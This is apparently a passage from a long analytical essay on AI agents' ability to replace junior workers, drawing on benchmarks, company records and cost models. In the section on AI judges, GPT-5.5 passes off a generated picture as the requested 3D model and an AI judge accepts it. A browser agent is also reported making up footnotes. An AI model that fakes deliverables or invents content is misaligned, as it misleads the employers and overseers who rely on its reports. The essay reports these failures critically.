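Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 led in July 2026 with 15.8%. Early reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave 16.1%. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the testing after 218 of the 240 projects. The two figures are consistent with 35 successes in 218 projects and 38 in the full 240, so 15.8% is the better figure to use.

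A much larger jump followed in November. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, published when the model was released.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Best OpenAI model compared | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |

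The best rate has therefore doubled about four times in just over a year, or roughly once every three months. It can't keep doubling for long, because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

Better models account for only part of the rise. In 2025, one of the standard set-ups stopped an agent after an hour by default, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate. By July 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The organisers also added a second agent to criticise each deliverable as a demanding client would, because agents tended to overrate their own work. The first agent revised the deliverable until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The choice of model still clearly mattered, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had the same kind of help in July and scored well below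 Fable 5.

A score of 41.3% is also better than it looks if one assumes that professionals would score 100%. The freelancers who set the standard sold jobs they had already completed, so the index contains no projects on which the professional failed. They also supplied the briefs and understood them. Nobody has reported how often a second freelancer, starting from the same brief, would produce work the evaluators accepted, though some surely would not.

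Outsiders can examine only ten of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, because the organisers keep the rest private to stop them leaking into training data. In its catalogue of benchmarks, Epoch AI gives the index the verdict "Not enough info".

### Why one model gets such different scores

GPT-5's two results cannot both describe its general ability to do "professional work". The scoring formula doesn't explain the gap between them, since both benchmarks can count a tie as a success for the agent. Harsher judging doesn't explain it either, because many of the GDPval deliverables that lost were still acceptable, so counting acceptable work as a success on both benchmarks would widen the gap.

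Shorter projects alone would probably not have raised GPT-5's score on the Remote Labor Index much, even though the freelance projects take about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the models' success rates in July were flat or rose slightly with the time the freelancer had needed. The agents failed at some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music, and finished some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

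The index differs mainly in the kind of work it covers. Six of its seven largest categories are video and animation, 3D modelling and computer-aided design, graphic design, game development, audio production and architecture. Music composition alone makes up about 6% of the projects. Very little of this resembles junior work in an accounts department or a law firm. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that requires a team or contact with the client, which excludes a lot of ordinary office work.

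In 2025, agents did well on the few projects that resembled office work. Their successes included writing reports, collecting data from websites and programming interactive charts, along with some audio and image work. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work, especially when that meant looking at a building or playing a game. Agents can check a column of figures much more easily. The index was therefore likely to understate how well agents would do at junior office work, and GDPval is the better guide.

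In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that selecting fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, is a mistake because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, quantitative trading and law, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models but would be a poor choice for studying entry-level work, since a great many juniors work in the omitted fields, and juniors' routine tasks are the ones for which an employer would least want to pay for the most expensive model.

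Unlike GDPval, the index offers some evidence that progress has extended beyond mathematics, code and other checkable work. Its results rose from 2.5% to 41.3% on projects that differ greatly from the tasks that suit RLVR, since a program can't easily check whether an advertisement looks professional. The rise doesn't show that skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work, as Amodei expects, because developers may also have trained their models on design projects.

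### AI judges and faked work

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so both teams tried to automate it. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare deliverables as their graders did, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement among the humans. The Center for AI Safety had less success. It built an agent that opened both deliverables in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's, then adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models overall. On newer models it was far too generous:

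| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's absolute scores were wrong, but it still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress. A bathroom renovation project shows how it could misjudge work. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned room, and GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive one made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but the actual model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but the judge, like the agents, was poor at operating that kind of software.

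A developer who used such a judge as a verifier would reward faked pictures and so train the model to produce more of them. The organisers adjusted their judge using older models' mistakes, and it failed when newer models produced more convincing work, even though nobody had trained those models to score well with it. An employer who has one agent check another's reports runs a similar risk each time the agent writing the reports is upgraded.

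### Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI's trials on its staff's work are much smaller, but they test something closer to what an employer would want to know. Anson Ho, a researcher there, began in February 2026 with three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an agent to do it alone, but the agents failed all three.

The most junior of these tasks was copying a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and its newsletter. Ho described it as mostly boring grunt work that takes about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy the article and resorted to reading the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, transferred the main text of the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the newsletter to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho gave agents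 only a 10% chance of doing the whole job by the end of 2026.

Another task tested whether an agent could use feedback, as the junior standard requires. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied, and Ho returned about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude added the missing graphs and links, but its revisions introduced new faults and left many inaccuracies, so Ho would have preferred to start again. Human juniors can have similar problems, but they usually improve within a few articles.

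By October the trial had grown to six models and 11 tasks. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of the models' work, but found that the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involve judgement or learning from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 was shown many of Epoch AI's graphics and asked for a new one in that style. It produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch AI designer made a simple one.

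The trial understates what agents can do for Epoch AI, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Later scores therefore cover only the work that agents still fail to do. Epoch AI now partly automates the chart-making step. One would expect automation of junior work to begin this way, with single routine steps, while the rest of the job remains.

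Newer models have not changed the overall result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard for employees, though Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects. Epoch AI's tasks require an agent to gather context that a freelancer's brief would supply, and its researchers were grading work they would have to publish under their own names. But the evidence comes from one small research organisation and a handful of tasks, many of which, such as planning a research project, no firm would give to a new employee.

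### What experienced professionals leave unmeasured

In one respect, all three comparisons set a higher standard than a comparison with junior staff would. GDPval required its professionals to have at least four years' experience and a record of promotion and management. The freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index had completed an average of 89 earlier Upwork jobs, and Epoch AI used the standard it expects of its own staff. A trainee would presumably lose most comparisons with a lawyer who has practised for 14 years, so an agent that also loses most of them could still be better than the trainee.

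The full brief and single attempt, however, favor the agent, because they leave out the questions and corrections that help a trainee improve a mediocre first draft. An agent might easily beat a trainee on the first draft but be less useful by the end of the week. Neither benchmark included juniors, so a score of 50% against experts can't be converted into a score against juniors.

GDPval's materials would make the missing comparison with trainees fairly easy to run. Trainees could attempt the same 220 tasks, and the same kind of grader could compare their work with that of the experts and agents without knowing who produced it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional's time costs $361 per task at median wages, or about $79,000 for all 220. Trainees would earn less but take longer, and grading would add to the cost. A second round could use the shortened prompts and let both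 trainees and agents question a supervisor, which would show how much of a junior's value lies in finding out what the manager wanted.

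## Records from workplaces that use agents

Records of agents used at work are more direct evidence than benchmarks of whether an agent can do a junior employee's job. Benchmark tasks come with instructions written for the test, whereas people at work give agents whatever they need done, often leaving out much of the context, and then decide whether to use the result. Most of the detailed records cover programmers and AI researchers, and some come from companies that sell the agents.

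### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI has given the fullest account of any company, and it covers the company's own research staff. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, that it had met the first goal. It defined an "automated research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

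This definition is easier to meet than the junior standard because it sets no success rate and doesn't require the system to report obstacles or improve with feedback. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

In January 2026, researchers at OpenAI used agents mainly to write code. By August they also relied heavily on agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-staffed channel where people were asking these questions instead. Agents seem to have taken over a routine service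 that employees used to provide.

To estimate how often agents succeed, OpenAI uses another AI agent as a classifier. It looks for evidence of how each delegated task turned out, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Tasks with an uncertain outcome don't count. On November 18, OpenAI published new estimates, made with an updated method, of how often agents finished without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

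| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Junior employees are allowed some help, so requiring agents to finish tasks alone holds them to a stricter standard. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that share also held under the newer method, agents that finished 13% of these tasks alone in March would have finished more than 26% when help was allowed. An intervention might mean rescuing a failing task or answering a question that any newcomer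 would ask, and these take very different amounts of a supervisor's time.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they may have learned to choose better. OpenAI cautioned that changes in delegation may account for part of the rise. Suppose agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks. If monitoring grew from one-fifth to two-fifths of the delegated work, and serving code made up the rest, the average would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. But the rise could also understate the agents' improvement, since OpenAI found that researchers delegated more demanding work as the year went on.

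Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also makes the agents look better than they are. It is easy to check whether a repaired program runs, while an error in a research summary may go unnoticed for months. The estimates therefore likely overrepresent checkable work, which is also the work that suits RLVR. The classifier can also make mistakes, as the Center for AI Safety's overgenerous judge did, although that judge had to assess quality, which is harder than checking whether a program ran.

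In interviews for the November report, the researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, though the question was hypothetical.

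### Verdict on the junior engineer's day

In May 2025, Douglas expected that by some point between the end of 2025 and May 2026, agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work. OpenAI estimated that in March 2026, agents working alone finished fewer than one in four of the two-to-four-hour tasks and about one in eight of the longer ones. If the rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose steadily until October, it was about 30% in May. By this measure, neither version of the forecast came true on time.

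Anthropic, where Douglas works, has published its own index of how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that the share was less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index weights tasks by the time a person would need, and Claude provides some of the ratings. Even if the ratings overstate Claude's share, the February figure is very low for a date inside the window.

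Research at a leading AI company is harder than fixing the small, well-described faults a junior programmer usually gets, so both companies' records are a stricter test than entry-level work requires. A junior might also need a whole day for something a skilled researcher does in three hours. On METR's self-contained software tasks, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was just over three hours in May. By the deadline, an agent could therefore work independently for a couple of hours on a well-specified task that required no knowledge of the company.

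Douglas was right about tidy tasks but too early about ordinary work inside a company. If OpenAI's two rates keep rising at the same pace, agents will finish half of the shorter tasks unaided from about December 2026 and half of the longer ones from about March 2027. Those dates are seven and ten months after the forecast's last date, which is a small miss for a forecast of this kind.

Naam also found a gap between benchmarks and company work at Google. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 41 times as long as those based on Google's internal records.

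### A company that ordered its programmers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are closer to a best case than to an average.

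| | Before the order | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer doubled, but AI may not account for all of the increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then adjusted for how output changed over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. If one developer went from 20 pull requests to 30 while those coworkers went from 20 to 22, the method would attribute to AI an increase by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.36.

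The main estimate was a factor of 1.46. Only about 12% came when a developer first took up the tools, and the rest built up with use. The size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more. Two stricter methods put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

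The pieces of work grew larger, whereas they would probably have shrunk if programmers had been splitting up their work to hit a target. Working on more days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall, but this is harder to interpret because He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

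Pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1 and reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same developers.

The company kept up partly by having people check less, which matters for the junior standard because that standard allows only light supervision. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence about residual errors, because programmers reverse a change when somebody notices that it is wrong, and fewer people were now looking. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

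Randomly assigning tools would remove the problem of self-selection. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that randomly assigned researchers either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Researchers using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6. This is a cleaner comparison than any company's records allow, but it compares one model with another rather than with no AI, and it covers a single task with an easily timed result.

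### From code to finished products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a code-hosting site, with records of their AI use. It compares developers who took up a tool with similar ones who had not. Coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code. It rose by a cumulative 140% once interactive agents were added and 180% with agents that work by themselves.

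The gain was smaller at later stages of software production. Commits rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases (the versions that developers make available to users) by 30%. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the loss to weak links, meaning the steps that still depend on people. Somebody has to decide what to build, check that the parts work together, and take responsibility for releasing it. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. At zero, more AI effort would be worthless without more human effort, and at a high value AI could simply take over from people. A standard formula from economics gives a sense of how strict 0.25 is. If coding C and the remaining human work H matter equally, then

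output = ((C⁻³ + H⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

where the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25). Let both start at 1. Raising C to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output to only 1.24. With unlimited coding, output would stop at 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption chosen for illustration, so it is partly luck that the answer lands near the 30% that Demirer and colleagues observed.

OpenAI's own records may contain another example. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, points out that charts in the November report show agent use rising about tenfold since July, with a similar trend in lines of code, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Experiments also need computing power, which agents can't supply by writing more code.

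The same thing would happen in a finance department. An agent might reconcile the March invoices in ten minutes instead of two days, but the supplier would still take a week to answer a query, and the manager would still have to approve the payments. The department would not produce many more sets of accounts, and would not want to. But it could employ fewer people to match invoices, so demand for juniors could fall a lot even if the number of finished products rose only a little.

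### Office departments outside software

Much less has been recorded about ordinary office departments. In a study of its own employees, OpenAI reports that its legal, finance and recruiting staff began using its agent Codex for most of their AI work around April 2026. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use grew 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. The average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI now generates more than 85% of their AI output with Codex.

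That 85% is a share of tokens, and agents can produce a great many tokens on one assignment, so the share of work that lawyers delegate could be much lower. The figures also don't include how often the lawyers accepted the result. The Next Web pointed out that every statistic in the study came from OpenAI, which has a financial incentive to promote the product. OpenAI could have published accurate figures and still chosen the flattering ones, and outsiders can't check what it left out.

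Even so, a company's records can show which tasks employees were willing to delegate when their own work was at stake, and no benchmark has that information. For the March invoices, the useful numbers would be the share of the agent's reports that the manager accepted, the minutes spent checking each one, and the number of mistakes found later. A finance department could collect all three without much trouble.

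### Who benefits from an assistant

The best-known study of an entry-level office job, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), is about a tool that helps people rather than replacing them. It covers 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compares those who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The workers had little control over when they got access, so self-selection is less of a worry than at the software company.

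Workers using the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In the 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34%. They found signs that newcomers improved sooner because the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers. The first draft dates from April 2023, so the assistant was far weaker than current agents.

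Among programmers, by contrast, senior people captured nearly all of the productivity gain from AI, according to *Who is using AI to code?* by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026). They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. Early-career programmers had no significant benefit, although they used AI for 37% of their code, against 27% for experienced programmers, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain was 27% for ordinary engineers and around 40% for more senior ones, but the differences were not statistically significant.

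The most likely explanation is that customer support and programming require different things of the person using the tool. Support staff answer many similar questions, so a novice can copy a good reply and soon hear from the customer whether it worked. A programmer has to judge whether unfamiliar code is right, and beginners are worse at that. Reconciling invoices is repetitive, like customer support, but as in programming, nobody complains immediately about a mistake.

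Help that makes novices more productive could lead employers to want more of them or fewer. If a support centre has a fixed number of customer issues, a 34% gain lets about 75 novices do the work of 100. The centre would need to handle about a third more issues to keep all 100 busy. Cheaper support might lead it to do so, for example by offering phone help at night or support for products that had none. It might also hire novices for jobs that used to require experience, since the assistant supplies some of what experienced workers know.

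The same knowledge makes it easier to do without the novice, because if an assistant can suggest the best worker's reply, a more reliable version can send it. In programming, the largest gain at He and colleagues' company went to managers, whose output rose by about 86%. He and colleagues suggest that managers who had written little code were contributing more. A manager who can use an agent to fix a small fault in the time it takes to explain it to a junior has less reason to delegate the work.

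Newcomers can lose openings even if nobody loses a job. In the 2023 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant made support workers more likely to stay. If a centre kept the same 100 posts and annual departures fell from 40 to 30, it would hire ten fewer newcomers a year.

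## What a finished task costs

An agent that can do a junior's work will replace juniors only if the finished work costs less. The most visible part of that cost is the inference cost, the price of running a trained model on a task. This price has to cover the developer's spending on training as well as the computing for the task. The employer also pays people to check the agent's work and redo what it gets wrong.

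### What more training costs

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated in November 2025 that developers need about 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computing for inference, when the model answers. The estimate comes from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024, which show the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. In one, the score rises from about 33% to 66% as reinforcement learning increases about 100-fold. In the other, it rises from about 20% to 80% as o1 uses about 100 times more computing to answer.

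Both graphs are roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same number of points. It adds 30 points for inference but only 16 or 17 for reinforcement learning. Because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth about half as much, developers need twice as many of them:

increase in reinforcement learning = (increase in inference)²

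For a 100-fold increase in inference, this gives 100² = 10,000. The readings themselves give about 4,300, but nobody can read the graphs that precisely. A later OpenAI graph fits 10,000 better, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold from early in o1's training to the end of o3's.

One reason is that each attempt gives the model so little information. A model learning to predict text gets a correction at every token. In RLVR, an attempt may run to 10,000 tokens and end in a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information, or a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Ord estimates that RLVR provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing as text prediction. The information per attempt also shrinks as the model nears a perfect pass rate. A pass or fail carries 0.81 bits when the model passes a quarter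 of the time but only 0.08 bits when it passes 99% of the time, so the last few errors take the most computing to train away.

Increasing reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers had done so little of it. In Ord's illustration, o1's reinforcement learning cost 1% as much as its pretraining. Ten times as much would have raised the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, a further tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. A chart from the AI company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the point of equal cost in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before further increases in reinforcement learning became too expensive.

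Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), replied that the data are too limited for strong conclusions. The slopes come from a few points on graphs whose computing axis had no numbers, although a later version of the o1 graph labels the relative amounts and confirms the 100-fold range. Training can also become more efficient. One paper on reinforcement learning reported a training recipe with more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. If developers could double the slope in OpenAI's graphs, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. Developers had little reason to improve efficiency when reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget, and they have probably since improved their algorithms and environments.

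METR's and the Remote Labor Index's results show that agents have improved quickly since Ord wrote. This doesn't settle the argument, because companies don't publish how much of the improvement came from more reinforcement learning and how much from better pretraining, better environments or more inference. Neither side has much evidence about the step from 80% to 99%. Ord thinks the straight lines are the middle of an S-shaped curve, in which case that step would cost more than the lines imply.

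An employer has less reason than a developer to worry about the cost of training, because all of a model's users share it. A $100 million training run adds only ten cents per task if the model does a billion tasks, but users pay the full cost of inference on every task. Ord's more serious point for employers is that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model it was probably derived from. At the same length of reasoning, the newer model was only a little better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times longer, and users pay for those extra tokens.

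Epoch AI agreed that this makes new abilities expensive when they first appear, but expected the cost to fall. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

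Some of the saving comes from better chips and more concise reasoning, and some from training small models to imitate large ones. Epoch AI warns that small models trained this way tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. An employer that switched to one might therefore save on computing but spend more on correcting mistakes.

### The hourly cost of an agent

In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, proposed a way to compare agents' running costs with wages:

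hourly cost = cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon ÷ length of the horizon

If an agent with a two-hour horizon uses $10 of computing on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $5, however quickly it finishes.

METR had published a graph showing the time horizon that several models reached at different levels of spending. Ord used it to work out hourly costs, which depended heavily on how close a model was to its limit. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest, but $13 once extra spending had nearly stopped helping. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same rate as the human engineers on the graph. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, and would still fail half the tasks of that length.

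Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend shows what agents can do regardless of cost, and affordable agents will fall further behind it. Ord acknowledged that the graph covered few models and that its costs for some OpenAI models were estimates based on o1, which may have made them look several times too expensive.

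A later reanalysis of METR's public data found no such rise. It estimated the cost of each run from its tokens and the model's list price, then divided that by the cost of a person doing the same task. For current frontier models, successful runs on tasks near the 50% horizon cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and this ratio had not risen as models improved. Tight spending limits also hardly slowed progress, as time horizons still doubled about every three months when a run counted as a success only if it cost less than 1/32 of the human price.

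The disagreement comes from how each calculation defines the cost of a task. Ord starts from the spending limit a model needs to reach a given horizon. But METR calculates the horizon from tasks of many lengths, and successes on very long tasks push it up. The limit has to be high enough to pay for those long tasks, and Ord's method then divides it by the much shorter horizon. GPT-5, for example, needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, although its successful runs on tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29. By the reanalysis's estimate, this inflated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also create a false trend.

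The reanalysis comes closer to what an employer would pay, but the 3% figure somewhat understates what agents cost. It leaves out failed runs, and agents probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failures made a clear difference for o1 and o3, but little for most other models. The 3% is also a share of what METR's professionals cost, which is more than juniors do. At $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60, or 9% of the pay of a junior on $40 an hour. If the agent needed two attempts, it would still cost only 18%. The Remote Labor Index also suggests that agents are cheap. Its largest budget was $150 for a project that took a freelancer 29 hours on average, or about $5 per hour of human work. Computing costs alone are therefore unlikely to protect junior jobs.

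### From attempts to accepted results

Employers pay for every attempt at a task but benefit only from results they can use. In an invented example, a junior spends three hours on a reconciliation at $40 an hour, and a manager on $100 an hour spends 20 minutes reviewing it, which costs $33. An agent's attempt costs $20 in computing and needs the same review. The agent succeeds 46% of the time, which was OpenAI's October estimate for research tasks of two to four hours. Assume for now that the manager spots every failure and that the junior always succeeds.

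An attempt with its review costs $53. If the firm keeps trying until the agent succeeds, and each attempt independently has a 46% chance of success, it needs 1/0.46 = 2.17 attempts on average. If it instead gives the task to the junior after one failed attempt, it pays for one attempt on every task and for the junior's work on 54% of them.

| How the firm gets the work done | Calculation | Average cost |
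|---|---|---|
| Agent, repeated until it succeeds | $53 ÷ 0.46 | $116 |
| Agent once, then the junior if it fails | $53 + 0.54 × $153 | $136 |
| Junior from the start | $120 + $33 | $153 |

(The averages use the unrounded review cost of $33.33.)

Trying the agent first lowers the average cost even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. This saves money whenever the agent's chance of success exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the cost of using the junior, which here is 53/153, or about 35%. At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, trying the agent first would have raised the average cost to $171. An agent can therefore go from wasting money to saving it within months while remaining far less dependable than a junior.

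By the same test, a second attempt saves money only if its own chance of success is above 35%. A first failure is often a sign that it isn't, since agents fail some tasks every time. The $136 figure doesn't rely on a second attempt, so it would hold even if retrying never helped.

Failed attempts may also have some value. If the junior could start from the agent's draft and save an hour, the average cost of trying the agent first would fall from $136 to about $115. But a draft with scattered errors can take longer to fix than to rewrite, as Ho found with Claude's article.

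### When the reviewer misses a mistake

A manager who has 200 invoices to check won't catch every failure. If the manager misses one failed attempt in ten, the firm accepts 51.4% of attempts instead of 46%, and the cost of retrying until it accepts one falls to $104. Poor checking makes the agent look cheaper because the firm stops paying for more attempts once it believes the work is finished, but about one accepted reconciliation in ten is wrong.

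Suppose each of these errors eventually costs the firm L dollars. If the junior's accepted work contains no errors, the agent is cheaper only while

$104 + 0.105 × L < $153

So L must be below about $470. A single overpayment of $500 that the firm never recovers would be enough to reverse the ranking. The limit turns out to be the same if the firm gives detected failures to the junior instead of retrying. It depends heavily on how many failures the manager misses:

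| Failures the manager misses | Cost per accepted result | Accepted results that are wrong | Error cost at which the junior becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $116 | 0% | Never |
| 1 in 50 | $113 | 2.3% | About $1,750 |
| 1 in 10 | $104 | 10.5% | About $470 |
| 1 in 4 | $90 | 22.7% | About $280 |

Juniors' accepted work contains mistakes too, so the limit depends on how many more errors get through with the agent than with the junior. If 2% of the junior's accepted reports were wrong, the limit would rise to about $580 in the "1 in 10" row and to more than $13,000 in the "1 in 50" row. The second figure is so much higher because the agent's accepted work in that row would be almost as good as the junior's.

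If an agent marks the invoices it is unsure about, the manager can find more of its mistakes in the same 20 minutes. This could be worth more to a finance department than a few extra percentage points of average success, although developers usually compete on average success.

Errors also do more damage in some tasks than in others. A wrong figure in an internal draft may take a few minutes to fix, while one in a tax return can bring a penalty. Firms can limit the damage, for instance by letting agents prepare payments but requiring a person to approve any above $1,000. They would likely start by automating work in which mistakes do little damage or are easy to reverse. Firms often give that kind of work to juniors for the same reason.

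### Whether checking costs more than computing

According to back-of-envelope models published in early 2026, the main cost of using agents on complex tasks is checking their work, not computing. In one model, an agent takes 80 steps for each hour of human work, at $0.22 a step, or $17.60. A person paid $150 an hour then spends 12 minutes checking that work, which costs $30. Checking is thus 63% of the total, about the same as in the invoice example. With other plausible inputs, the share ranges from 45% to 70%.

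These figures are assumptions, since nobody had measured how long firms spend checking agents' work. *GDPval* offers a rough comparison. Its graders took over an hour to compare deliverables that take a professional about seven hours to produce, so grading took at least 14% as long as the work itself. A manager's review could be shorter, because the graders had to rank several versions, or longer, because they didn't have to correct any.

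If checking does cost this much, the cost of an accepted result falls more slowly than the price of computing. At the slower of Epoch AI's two rates, the price of an attempt in the invoice example would fall from $20 to $4 in a year, which would cut the cost of an accepted result from $116 to $81. Halving the review time instead would save about as much. Doubling the success rate to 92% would halve the cost to $58, because the firm pays for both computing and checking every time an attempt fails.

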